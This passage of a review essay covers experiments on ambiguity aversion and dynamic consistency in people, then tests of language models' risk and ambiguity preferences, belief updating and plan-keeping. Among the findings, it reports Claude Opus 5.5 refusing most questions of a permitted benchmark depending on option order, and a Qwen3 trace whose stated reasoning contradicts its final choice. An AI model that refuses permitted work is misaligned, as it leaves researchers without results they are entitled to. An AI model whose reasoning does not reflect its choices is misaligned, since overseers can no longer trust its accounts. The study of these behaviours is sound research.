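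If a pessimistic subject imagines that Nature picks the bag's contents after the random selection, that selection offers no protection, so the known bag should be as popular in the last two groups as in the first two. Reversal of order predicts that it will be less popular, as it was in the main study. The single-choice groups also test whether people toss coins in their heads. If they do, filling the bag after they choose should remove their hedge and increase the share who prefer the known bag.

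The experimenters planned for 80 subjects in each group, but the pandemic stopped them at 215 in total. Filling the bag later made no detectable difference in the single-choice groups, so the experiment gave no evidence that subjects tossed coins in their heads. The share choosing the known bag was 11 percentage points lower in the two groups with random selection than in the two without it (p = 0.093). Baillon and colleagues infer that about a quarter of the ambiguity-averse subjects followed reversal of order, and that the rest either treated the questions separately or cared about when the bag was filled.

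That reading relies on the follow-up's 11-point difference being smaller than the 21 points in the main study, but with groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. The follow-up is compatible with both theories and probably too small to show which is right.

### Choosing again after the news

None of these subjects could change their bets once the coin or die had landed, so the experiments tested how people value a plan but not whether they would carry it out.

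Dominiak and colleagues tested the second question with Ellsberg's three-colour urn. In the colours used earlier, with black and yellow in unknown proportion, their subjects chose between red and black, and between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". They then made both choices again, assuming that the ball wasn't yellow. A correct bet paid €4. If the experimenters drew a yellow ball for the second pair of questions, they kept drawing until they got another colour.

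Subjects also rated how strongly they liked each option they chose. The experimenters left out six of the 90 subjects, who had given at least one choice a rating of zero and so might have been indifferent. The other 84 fell into these groups:

| | Ambiguity averse | Ambiguity neutral | Ambiguity seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamically consistent and consequentialist | – | 21 | – |
| Consequentialist only | 35 | 3 | 6 |
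| Dynamically consistent only | 6 | – | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The dashes mark combinations that the design rules out. Overall, 77% of subjects were consequentialist and 32% were dynamically consistent. The design gives people more ways to be consequentialist, so these rates need to be compared with those from random answers. If the subjects who were not ambiguity neutral had answered the later questions at random, 50% of them would have been consequentialist and 25% dynamically consistent. The actual figures were 79% and 12%, so they broke their plans more often than they would have by answering at random.

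The subjects' choices also give some evidence about how people update. Of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects who were only consequentialist, 83% preferred red after the news in both questions, as maxmin with prior-by-prior updating predicts. The other 17% preferred black in both, as maximum likelihood updating predicts.

However, the subjects marked all their answers on one sheet and never received the news before choosing. They may have treated the later questions as new bets on a different urn. If so, they had no earlier plan to depart from. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) instead gave 157 students in Rotterdam real news before they chose.

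Their main bag held 200 numbered cards. Of these, 66 were red, and the other 134 were blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Each colour had as many odd numbers as even ones. Subjects named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even, with a prize of €10. Let M be the number of odd blue cards, so that there are 67 − M even yellow ones. The number of winning cards for two of the plans is

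blue if odd, yellow if even: M + (67 − M) = 67

red either way: 33 + 33 = 66

The odd or even number serves the same purpose as the coin in the marble experiment. Betting "blue if odd, yellow if even" is a hedge that wins on 67 cards whatever the mix, which is slightly better than betting on red. A volunteer had already drawn the winning card. After subjects named their colours, the volunteer revealed whether the card's number was odd or even, and subjects chose a colour again. If the number is odd, the hedge becomes a bet on blue with an unknown chance of winning, while red still has a known chance of 33%. An ambiguity-averse agent that ignores what can no longer happen then switches to red.

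To test consequentialism, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared this last choice with a bet that involved no announcement, on a separate bag of 100 cards with the same known share of red. Of the 51 subjects they classed as ambiguity averse, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Among all subjects, 66% were dynamically consistent and 73% were consequentialist.

These figures probably overstate how well people keep to their plans. Nineteen of the ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied both requirements, which should be impossible for an ambiguity-averse agent that always takes the better chance of winning. Eighteen of them had planned to bet on red either way, although the hedge had one more winning card, and then stuck with red. The announcement gave them no reason to change this plan, because red has the same known chance before and after it. If we don't count people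 who planned to bet on red either way as dynamically consistent, the share among ambiguity-averse subjects drops to 18%. That is close to the 14.5% that Bleichrodt and colleagues quote from the published version of the three-colour experiment.

The clearest evidence comes from the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who had chosen a hedge. After the announcement, 17 of them switched to red and only 4 kept their plan. Only 2 (about 10%) of the ambiguity-neutral subjects who had chosen a hedge switched to red. The 17 ambiguity-averse subjects who switched behaved much like the maxmin program that swapped its mixed bet after the toss.

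This also explains how people can seem to accept reversal of order and still be dynamically inconsistent. A person can value the hedge equally in both orders when they cannot change it, but still abandon it when they learn the first piece of news and can choose again.

Several details limit what we can conclude. Switching to red cost subjects only about 5 cents on average, so the experiment doesn't show that people would abandon a valuable plan. Subjects also didn't know that they would get to choose again, so we can't tell whether they would have acted as naive, sophisticated or resolute agents if they had known. Each subject also drew an envelope at the start that determined which decision would count. Baillon and colleagues used nearly the same method and found that it hid almost half of the ambiguity aversion, so more than the 51 people classed as ambiguity averse may have been so.

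### Known chances, one step at a time

With known chances, experimenters can break the conflict into smaller steps. In the common-ratio problem, an experimenter can get from the choice between two small chances to the choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000 through a series of changes that each look harmless:

1. Offer the 25% chance of 3,000 and the 20% chance of 4,000 as one-stage lotteries.
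2. Describe each as a two-stage lottery, with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage. Reduction of compound lotteries says this makes no difference.
3. Describe the same options as plans in a single decision tree, and ask people to commit to one before the first stage. Under frame independence, the new description makes no difference.
4. Let people choose only after they have survived the first stage. Under timing independence, they choose what they would have committed to.
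5. Remove the first stage altogether. Under separability, people ignore a risk they have already survived.

If someone's preference differs between the first and last steps, it must have changed at a step in between. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used real money to test four principles, each of which says that preferences don't change at a particular step. Their design assumed none of the four. They found a violation of timing independence, the principle that people choose the same option whether they commit to it in advance or decide later. This violation is the closest counterpart to the broken plans in the urn experiments, and most existing theories of dynamic choice assume that it doesn't happen.

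In *Are bygones bygones?* (2005), Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer looked more closely at the last step. Their subjects chose between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group just made this choice. The others first had to survive a risk that eliminated them with probability ¾. Some picked one of eight squares, six of which were losing, and others picked six of eight squares, one of which was losing. Both methods give the same chance of survival, but choosing six safe squares in a row might make people feel luckier.

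Surviving a risk should make people gamble more if, like Machina's agent, they still take account of the risk they have borne, and less if they follow the maxim "don't push your luck". The experiment found no statistically significant effect in either direction, and about half of the subjects who reached the choice took the gamble. However, only 50 and 46 of the 377 participants survived the two versions of the risk, so the experiment could have missed a difference of 15 points between those who had survived a risk and those who hadn't faced one.

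The experimenters accepted this loss because paying for one randomly chosen task out of several would have undermined the test. The random draw at the end adds another chance move to the decision tree, and predicting how people respond to the larger tree requires assuming some of the principles being tested. This is a problem for tests of dynamic choice even if nobody dislikes ambiguity.

In *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, Hey and Paradiso (1999) asked 40 students in York how much they would pay for each of three versions of the same problem. In the first version, they would choose after the first chance event. In the second, they would have to commit to a choice before it. In the third, they would choose between one-stage lotteries.

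| Options | Choose later | Commit first | One stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of £4 or 24% chance of £12 | £4.51 | £2.42 | £3.92 |
| 60% chance of £4 or 48% chance of £7 | £3.30 | £1.93 | £3.24 |
| 30% chance of £4 or 6% chance of £40 | £7.77 | £4.06 | £6.99 |

The students bid about the same for two of the versions and much less for the one that made them commit first. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may not know what they will want later, or may like to put decisions off. But the bids don't measure only the value of the lotteries. In the last row, the better option pays £2.40 on average, and students bid more than three times that to choose later. A preference for one version also doesn't show that people would choose differently within it, which is what Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden tested.

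The results may also depend on the probabilities used. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested the same people on several versions of the common-ratio problem and found that the level of the probabilities plays an important role in violations of both reduction and dynamic consistency. Testing people on only one set of prizes and probabilities could therefore give a misleading idea of how consistent they are.

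### Explaining the bet

An experimenter can also keep the order of events the same and change how people think about it. Kuzmics and colleagues did this with their urn of 49 white and 51 red balls and a second urn with an unknown mix of green and yellow balls. Each student made one choice, for a prize of $10. Some could bet only on white, green or yellow. Others could also choose a coin bet, in which a volunteer would draw the balls and then toss a coin to decide whether the bet was on green (heads) or yellow (tails).

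Before choosing, some students watched short videos about the coin. One video starts from the colour of the ball. Whether it is green or yellow, the coin gives an even chance of winning. The other starts from the coin. Heads leaves the student with a bet on green and tails with a bet on yellow, and the chance of winning either bet is unknown. Both descriptions are correct, and neither video recommends a choice. Students who couldn't choose the coin bet heard about an imaginary coin instead.

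| Videos | White, no coin bet offered | White, coin bet offered | Coin bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Starting from the ball | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Starting from the coin | – | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The two videos present the draw-first and coin-first ways of valuing the same bet. The share choosing the coin bet was 67% after one and 41% after the other, a difference that chance would produce only about once in 75 experiments. The coin toss always came last, so only the explanation differed. In the experiments with marbles and chips, moving the actual toss or die roll changed choices by only two or three percentage points. But the videos may have changed more than the order in which students thought about the bet. The first ends by comparing a 50% chance with the 49% for white, which nearly reveals the answer, while the second gives no chance of winning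 for the coin bet.

Kuzmics and colleagues treat the choices of students who saw both videos as the best guide to what people want on reflection. The share betting on white fell from 37% to 23% when the coin bet was on offer and rose from 45% to 58% when it wasn't. We would expect this from people who dislike ambiguity and will use a coin to remove it if somebody else makes the result binding. The result gives some support to both Raiffa, who thought people would accept the hedge once they understood it, and Ellsberg, who thought they would still avoid the unknown urn without the hedge.

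The evidence is stronger for the fall than for the rise. Without the coin bet, choices after both videos did not differ significantly from choices with no video (p = 0.14). The difference between 58% and 23% is highly significant, but Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. Among students without the coin bet, 17% said the videos had made their preference less clear, compared with 3% of students with it.

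No theory of ambiguity aversion discussed so far explains why 23% of the students still bet on white. They had seen the argument for the coin and could have had somebody else carry out the bet for them, yet they chose a 49% chance over a 50% chance. Models in which timing matters can't explain this either, because the students knew that the coin would come last, and in that order even a coin-first thinker has a complete hedge.

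## Do language models depart from expected utility in single choices?

A language model that maximised expected utility with a single probability distribution would not face the conflict between ambiguity aversion, consequentialism and dynamic consistency that people face in these experiments. A change of prompt might still lead it to break a plan. The conflict therefore matters for language models only to the extent that they depart from expected utility.

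Risk aversion alone is consistent with expected utility. A model that takes $45 for certain over a coin toss for $100 gives up $5 of expected value, but this fits a utility function that flattens out as the amounts grow, and an agent with such a function keeps its plans. The departures that can make an agent abandon its plans are ambiguity aversion and choices that no utility function fits, such as the ones people make in the common-ratio problem. Many studies of language models instead measure how far choices fall from maximizing expected value, so a model can do badly in them without violating any axiom of expected utility.

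### Testing the axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* tested whether open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, released in 2024 and 2025, satisfy four axioms that together imply expected utility when probabilities are known.

- **Completeness:** the model compares the same two options twice, with their order swapped. It fails if its choice changes or if it calls them incomparable.
- **Transitivity:** the model compares all three pairs from a set of three options, and its choices must not form a cycle.
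- **Continuity:** the model chooses between $20 for certain and a lottery that pays $30 with chance p and $10 otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, the model should switch only once.
- **Independence:** the model compares two lotteries, then compares them again after the experimenter has mixed each with the same third lottery. Its preference should not reverse.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once.

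The independence test is weaker than it sounds, because the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model can pass by following that instruction, whatever it would have preferred without it. The sample question is also a very easy choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money to less picks the first option, including people who reverse their preference in the common-ratio problem.

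A model's choice does not always follow from its reasoning. In one of the printed reasoning traces, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that it couldn't really receive money and should therefore respond "Indifferent", but it then chose the $30.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, from July 2026, removed reasoning by making twelve models answer with a single token. The options were investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (how widely the return varies). The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models rejected investments that were clearly worse. But reordering the list, or adding a third option that was worse than one of the others, could change how highly a model valued an option. These effects changed the strength of a preference more than its direction, so they altered choices mainly when two options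 were nearly equal in value. This is a reason for caution about any experiment whose options are equally good by design, such as Ellsberg's question.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

The benefit of reasoning also appears in models from large companies. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models three pairs of gambles that resembled classic examples from psychology without copying them, to reduce the chance that the models had memorised the answers. They also gave the gambles to 360 people in the United States, and compared both groups' choices with those of a hypothetical agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

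The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025 and trained to reason, made choices that had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the imaginary agent. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also from 2025. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because people often depart from expected value on gambles of this kind.

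Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the split. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, but a version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. Asking for a mathematical explanation was less effective than this training. Models were typically closest to the imaginary agent when the prompt asked for a one-sentence justification.

Ge and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant changes to a question affected each model's choices. For each question, they calculated the gap between the highest and lowest rates at which the model chose a given gamble across the different versions. The model's consistency score is 1 minus its average gap. For example, a model that picks a gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second has a gap of 0.5 on that question. If it has the same gap on every question, its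 order consistency is 0.5. Prompt consistency is calculated the same way, using versions that ask for different kinds of explanation.

Frame consistency tests whether an agent's preference between two gambles reverses when the gains are changed to losses. A risk-neutral agent's preference does reverse, but a cautious agent may prefer the safer gamble both times. Ordinary risk aversion can therefore cause a low score for frame consistency, but not for order consistency.

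Changes in order had almost no effect on the reasoning models, and changes in explanations and framing had little effect. All three changes strongly affected the conversational models. People were much more like the reasoning models, in that order and framing had little effect on them.

### Calculating the expected value

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most recent evidence. In its basic task, a model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that varies from 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens have no value outside the experiment. The sure amount at which the model switches is its certainty equivalent. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens but takes the sure amount when it is 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk neutral.

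| OpenAI model | Certainty equivalent, in tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 |

Newer models also gave steadier answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the order of the options made no difference, and rewording the prompt or adding irrelevant sentences had almost no effect. Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the frontier models. Its certainty equivalent changed by almost a token when the options were reordered, and by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the prompt presented the sure amounts together or one at a time.

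Mikaelson and colleagues think both trends occur because newer models more often calculate the expected value and act on it. This calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. Older OpenAI models were closer to risk neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

Older models could already calculate expected value. The study examined 13,538 replies in which a model went against expected value, in token gambles with money attached and in realistic stories about topics such as medicine and farming. Most of the models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and it was rarely wrong. But older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often put the story ahead of the expected value. Among replies that did follow expected value, the share in which the model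 ignored the story completely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model's written reasoning may not be what determines its choice, as the Qwen3 trace suggests, but newer models' choices also followed expected value more often.

An earlier generation of models seems to have moved in the opposite direction. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from 2022 to 2024 on six questions where people's preferences typically violate standard theory. Advanced models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were about 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to give the answer classed as rational. The questions differ from the token gambles, so the two trends aren't strictly comparable. But both could be real if earlier training mainly taught models to answer as people do and later training put more weight on mathematics.

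### Caution that expected utility allows

Even the newest models don't always follow expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered gambles with an even chance of winning 50% more or 50% less than a given amount. With an average payoff of $10, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the gamble, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing. At $10 million, the first two gave up about 15% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8%. This pattern is compatible with expected utility, because a utility function that bends more sharply at large amounts would produce it. But a test with small amounts gives a poor idea of how a model would handle large ones.

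Some choices seem to violate expected utility only because the experimenter measured the wrong quantity. In one story, an AI system can make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making either 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the 14 and explained that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If that explanation is accurate, the number of unreviewed decisions isn't its utility, and turning down the gamble's higher average doesn't violate expected utility. Similarly, when a story stated that a low outcome would close a bridge or cause a bank to be seized, models departed from expected value but gave almost the same answers when the researchers reworded the story. A utility function that drops sharply at the threshold for closure or seizure would fit those answers.

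Models' choices about investments are harder to explain as simple calculation. All twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* were risk averse, although the prompt stated each option's expected return, so they didn't need to work it out. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse in a story about a pension fund, although they were close to risk neutral in almost every other story. Perhaps models were trained on so much advice about careful investing that they apply it even when the gamble has the higher expected return. Developers can also change a model's risk aversion through further training. The study trained an open model to have preset levels of risk aversion, and the model's later choices matched those levels closely.

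Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of the questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. No utility function explains its refusals. In the story about unreviewed decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

Results for one model can also differ greatly between studies. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble in 32% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and in 23% of trials where it had the lower, so expected value hardly affected its choices. In the benchmark's dollar gambles, the same model was close to risk neutral from $10 to $10 million.

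The range of probabilities tested is another limit. The benchmark's gambles all had even odds, and an agent that treats a probability of ½ correctly may still distort one of 1% or 99%. *Sparks of Rationality* used probabilities from 30% to 70% and found almost no distortion in Qwen3-4B when it could reason. When Bini and colleagues asked models about a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning or losing $5,000, GPT-4 gave the answers classed as rational 92% of the time. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did, though they didn't give the typical human answers either. So current models may still reverse their preferences in problems like the common-ratio one.

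### The unknown urn

Results are much more uniform in experiments on ambiguity. In *Sparks of Rationality*, when the prize was for drawing red, most models picked the urn with known proportions almost every time, far more often than people do.

Olmo3-7B's instruction-following version chose each urn about half the time, but it was mostly following the order of the options. The experimenters had shuffled that order, so a model that always picks the option in the same position would choose the known urn on about half the trials. The 50% rate is therefore not evidence of neutrality or any other attitude to ambiguity. Averaging over both orders can hide this, so experimenters need to look at the results for each order separately.

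The prompt asked only about red, which isn't enough to show Ellsberg's pattern. Bini and colleagues asked about both colours. Their known urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, their unknown urn held 100 balls, and a correct bet paid $20. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times, and they chose the known urn for both colours in all 400 answers.

That prompt always listed the known urn first. The models probably weren't just choosing the first option, because all four chose the second option at least once in nearly every answer to another question with the same layout. But position could matter more when the options are as close as they are here. The wording is also nearly identical to Ellsberg's, so the models may have recognised a famous puzzle and reproduced the usual human answer.

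The larger problem is that both urns paid the same prize. A model that gives red and black a probability of ½ each in the unknown urn values all the bets equally, but it still has to pick one. If it always breaks the tie in favour of the known urn, it will look completely ambiguity averse even though it maximises expected utility. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump doesn't work on such an agent, because it won't pay even a cent extra to bet on the known urn.

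There is good evidence that models choose the sure amount in ties under risk. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports that GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, among others, took a gamble on at least 94% of trials when its expected value exceeded the sure amount, and on at most 10% when it was lower. When the two were equal, most of the nine models in the study took the gamble on only 11% to 38% of trials. The risk-neutral models in the token experiment do the same, since a score of 9.5 means they take 10 tokens for certain over a gamble worth 10 on average.

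Paying slightly more for the unknown urn would separate ambiguity aversion from tie-breaking, as Baillon and colleagues did with people by adding 20 cents. If the known urn pays $30, a model that only breaks ties should switch when the unknown urn pays $31. A maxmin agent that thinks the share of winning balls could be as low as 0.4 would keep choosing the known urn until the unknown urn's prize reached $37.50, because 0.4 × 37.50 = 0.5 × 30. Neither of the two experiments on ambiguity varied the prizes in this way. They found a nearly universal preference for the known urn when the prizes were equal, which is consistent with both explanations.

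Even this preference can shift for reasons unrelated to the urns. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that Qwen3-4B chose the known urn less often when its internal activity was altered in a direction associated with sadness, but slightly more often when it was asked to act sad. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to decide as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers across the six preference questions by only about 4 percentage points.

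A later study with urns doesn't settle the matter. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used Ellsberg-style bets to estimate how reliably the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, follow subjective expected utility. As Helzner points out, the method can't detect ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that the model has a single set of probabilities and sometimes makes errors. The analysis also shows that an agent's beliefs are hard to separate from its utilities with a realistic number of choices. A model that turns down a bet on an uncertain event may think the event unlikely or may not value the prize much.

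### When there is no probability to multiply by

Ambiguity aversion may persist even as more models calculate expected values, because the calculation requires a probability. An even chance of 20 tokens has an expected value of ½ × 20 = 10. A bet that pays 20 tokens if blue is drawn from a bag of unknown composition has an expected value of b × 20, where b is the probability of drawing blue. The rule "take the higher expected value" doesn't determine b.

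A model has to handle the missing value of b in some other way. If it treats the colours alike and sets b to ½, it is neutral towards ambiguity and values each colour at 10 tokens. If it uses the maxmin rule with a range from 0.4 to 0.6, it values each at 8. Both methods use correct arithmetic and give stable answers however the question is worded, but only the first is expected utility. A model that uses the second has the same preferences that made the maxmin program give up its mixed bet after the toss.

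With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B followed expected value almost exactly when the prompt stated the chances, yet it still strongly favoured the known urn. Halevy found that nearly all people who correctly multiplied out the known chances in a compound lottery were also neutral towards ambiguity. Qwen3-4B may differ from people in this respect, but the experiment didn't include a compound lottery, and the model may have picked the known urn only to break a tie between urns it valued equally.

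The probabilities that models supply themselves aren't always coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, set to a low level of reasoning and asked each question in a separate chat. It gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election, and somebody else a 55% chance. It put the chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 at 35%, and the chance of no such event at 88%.

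In both examples the two numbers add up to more than 1, as in the Dutch book about rain. An ambiguity-averse agent would instead value the two sides together at less than the prize, so these errors aren't a sign of hidden ambiguity aversion. The examples were chosen to illustrate incoherence, so they don't show how common such errors are or in which direction they usually go. But they show that a model can calculate expected values perfectly and still fail to maximise expected utility, because the probabilities it uses change with the question.

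A record of past results tells a model less than a stated chance but more than no information at all. Ge and colleagues replaced the stated chances in some of their questions with lists of 20 or 100 payoffs, so the models had to estimate the chances. Every model they tested from a large company then moved away from expected value and towards the human pattern. Among the reasoning models, the shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was very large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, moved closer to expected value. Some of the models' shift may be reasonable, since a gamble with a 70% chance of winning can easily win 15 times in 20, and a model that estimates the chance from the list will then use 75%.

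There seems to be no published test of ambiguity aversion on models released in the second half of 2026. The nine models in the main part of Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark were all told the odds, which were even. The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models that chose between the urns date from 2025 and made that choice only for a bet on red. The evidence on Ellsberg's full question, which covers both colours, comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, before the shift towards acting on expected value.

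## Do language models update, plan and act consistently over several steps?

A single choice can show that a model dislikes ambiguity, but not whether it would abandon a plan because of it. To test this, an experimenter could offer a model the mixed bet on the coin and the marble, tossing the coin before the draw in one version and after it in the other. Or the experimenter could ask the model for a binding plan, announce some news and compare the plan with its later choice. Nobody seems to have published either experiment with a language model. Existing studies cover repeated gambles, how models revise their probabilities, and whether they act on the probabilities they give.

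### Choosing again after a loss

The closest evidence on plans and later choices comes from a slot machine. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a balance of $100 and a machine that wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake. Every dollar bet therefore loses ten cents on average, and a model can stop whenever it likes. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B played under four rules about the stake:

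| Who sets the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The experimenters, at $70 | 2% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model, again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model, again each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The model got into trouble when it could choose a new stake after a loss. The experiment doesn't quite show that the model abandoned a plan, because nobody asked it beforehand what it would stake after each result. A plan can call for a higher stake after a loss, and an agent following that plan would chase its losses. The low bankruptcy rates with fixed stakes also have other explanations. Losing a $70 bet leaves $30, which is too little for another bet of the same size, and when Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison, Llama placed a bet in only 56 of the games with a fixed stake.

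A second game gives closer evidence of a broken plan. In each round the models could leave or pick one of three losing gambles, and some prompts asked them to set their own profit goal. With those prompts, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%. Counting only explicitly stated goals, models raised their goal during play in 25% to 37% of games. A goal of $150 implies a plan to stop at $150, so a model that gets there and raises the goal has departed from its plan in a situation it foresaw. But the goal wasn't binding and may have been only a hope. The result is relevant to dynamic consistency under risk, but it doesn't show anything about reversal of order or whether ambiguity makes plans harder to keep.

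Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents a task without uncertainty, modeled on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1 and end the episode, or wait. An agent that waited to the end received 2. In 84,540 runs with eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, the agents waited to the end about 82% of the time.

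An agent that discounts future rewards at a constant rate has more reason to wait at each step, because the larger reward stays the same size and gets closer. If it waits at the first step, it should therefore never claim at the fifteenth. Some agents did, but this may be little more than noise. About 6% of agents claimed at the first step. For the rest, a 0.7% chance of claiming at each later step would be enough to produce the overall claim rate, and a model that samples its answers could easily make errors that often.

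Some of the early exits were probably also role-play. Some agents had prompts describing them as children or as craving marshmallows. Agents playing children gave impulse as their reason in 54% of their exits, compared with 19% for agents playing old people. Among the agents that claimed, those that used more words like "because" and "however" contradicted themselves more often, but the correlation was only 0.04, and the rates were low (1.9% in the top quarter and 0.4% in the bottom quarter). The study tests whether agents keep to a course of action over time, but it can't test any axiom about risk or ambiguity because every payoff is certain.

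### A wrong update and a broken plan

Much of the other evidence concerns how models revise their beliefs, which is a separate question from whether they keep their plans. An agent can keep or abandon a plan whether its beliefs are good or bad.

Suppose an agent thinks a patient has a 30% chance of an illness. A test comes back positive half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of illness is 50% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one. If treatment is worthwhile above 45%, the agent plans to treat after a positive result. But suppose that when the positive result arrives, the agent raises its estimate only halfway, from 30% to 40%. It then decides not to treat, so the updating error has made it depart from its plan. If treatment is instead worthwhile above 35%, the agent still treats as planned despite the same error, because 40% is above the threshold.

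The maxmin program with the three-colour urn, by contrast, applied Bayes' rule correctly to every distribution in its range but still abandoned its bet on "black or yellow". Training to update more accurately would not stop such an agent from abandoning its plans. Comparing an agent's updates with Bayes' rule can therefore show when inaccurate updating causes broken plans, but not when ambiguity does.

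### How models revise their beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, used medical records from 767 patients to compare a model's updated probabilities with those implied by Bayes' rule. They showed the model some of a patient's measurements and obtained its probability of diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and obtained a new probability. They also asked the model how likely the remaining measurements were with and without diabetes, and used its answers to calculate what the new probability should have been.

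The average squared difference between the two ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which corresponds to typical gaps of 24 and 50 percentage points. Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis worse after seeing all the measurements than after seeing only some.

These gaps are large, but part of them may come from how Pal and colleagues measured belief. The model had to answer T or F without reasoning, and they took the share of probability it put on T as its belief. A model that thinks diabetes is 70% likely, and always gives the more likely answer, would put nearly all its probability on T. The experiment tests whether models update by Bayes' rule, but not how they plan or handle ambiguity.

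Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models to write their probabilities as numbers and used a check that needs no likelihoods. An agent's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely it thinks each piece is. For example, if the only two possible pieces of news are equally likely and would lead to probabilities of 50% and 10%, the current probability should be 30%. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout typically missed this equality by much more than a statistical model trained on the same kind of data, and none of the three was consistently the best. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Fabian Falck and colleagues found violations of a related condition in simple synthetic experiments in 2024.

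An agent can pass this check and still break its plans. The agent that moves only halfway gives 40% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one. These also average 30%, so it passes, but it doesn't follow its plan to treat.

In both studies, the models judged patients from a description. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had them learn from their own wins and losses. For 250 trials, a model chose between two planets, each of which either paid or cost it 100 gold coins. At any time, one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%, or both won half the time. The prompt told the model that the better planet might change, but not when, or what the chances were. These are the results when the changes followed a random pattern, next to human results from a similar task:

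| | Switched after a loss | Trials spent on the old planet after a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 11 |
| People | 50% | 3 |

Even the better planet loses one time in five, so switching after every loss would be a mistake, and the second column is therefore more informative. When the changes followed a fixed cycle instead, picking at random would win 125 of 250 trials on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 won 84, GPT-5.2 won 120 and Gemini 3 Flash won 126.

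The task involves ambiguity because the planets' chances were unknown, but the models never had to choose between a known and an unknown chance, and they never stated a plan. A model that treats reversals as rare may be following a reasonable plan based on a wrong assumption. The study therefore provides evidence about learning but doesn't show whether the models are dynamically consistent.

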